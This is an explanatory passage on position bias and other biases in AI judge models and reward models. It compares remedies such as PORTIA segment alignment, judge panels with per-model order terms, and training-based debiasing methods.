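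Scorers still have their other biases. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement of the writer's race to the better answer, one reward model lost 55 percent of its correct verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that prompted models can also favor certain positions in the list of possible scores. On a coarse scale, two good answers will often get the same score, which leaves a ranking without a winner even when a direct comparison might have found a small difference.

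### Aligning the answers

PORTIA, an older method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Split and Merge*, divides each answer into segments, matches segments with similar content and presents the matching segments together. The judge then compares the two introductions with each other and the two conclusions with each other, instead of reading one whole answer before the other.

On 11,520 pairs, PORTIA raised the consistency of every judge tested, with an average relative improvement of 47 percent. It fixed about 80 percent of GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts and raised its consistency to up to 98 percent. Those judges are now obsolete. PORTIA also still has to put one answer first within each matched part. It is better suited to answers with parallel parts than to answers such as two proofs that take different routes, where splitting could separate a step from the reason for it.

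### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. It requires one call per judge and reduces position bias only if the judges are biased in different directions. Xu and colleagues estimated an order term for each of 15 judges, and ten terms were positive and five negative. The table shows the terms for eight of these judges and how often each judge would pick the first of two equally good answers.

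| Judge | Order term | First of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.01 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% |

The last four judges identified all five best answers in every set, so a strong judge can still have a large order term. Their position preferences did not reduce their accuracy here because every pair appeared in both orders.

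Suppose a panel of three judges votes independently on two equally good answers shown in a fixed order. A majority of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first answer 86 percent of the time, more often than any of the three would alone. A majority of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would pick it 49 percent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to remove the bias, since the first panel includes models from two companies.

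A balanced panel may become unbalanced on new material, as the two estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. Showing each judge the answers in a random order is more reliable than looking for judges whose leans cancel, and it costs nothing extra. A panel may still be worth paying for if its members make different mistakes about quality.

The table compares these methods. Judging both orders, for reference, takes two calls per pair and needs no special access.

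| Method | Calls per pair in use | Access needed | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted order term (DIAL) | 1, plus a small swapped sample | Verdicts and their order, some human labels | Each judge's average lean | Leans that vary with quality |
| BayesJudge | 2 per judge | Verdicts with ties allowed | Average lean, while keeping ties separate | Leans that vary with quality |
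| Swapped training copies | 1 | Model weights, labeled pairs | The incentive to favor one slot | Some flips, especially in weak judges |
| Reward for being right in both orders | 1 | Model weights, labeled pairs | The reward for always picking one slot | Errors the labels don't correct |
| Training on misleading cues | 1 | Model weights, labeled pairs, a teacher model | About half the sensitivity to 12 biases combined | An unknown amount of position bias |
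| Pointwise scoring | 2, or 1 per answer across many systems | Ordinary access | Any effect of answer order | Equal scores, rubric order, preferences for style |
| Aligned segments (PORTIA) | 1 or more, plus splitting | Ordinary access | Many flips in older judges | Order within each matched part |
| Panel in a fixed order | 1 per judge | Several judges | Leans in opposite directions | Any lean the judges share |
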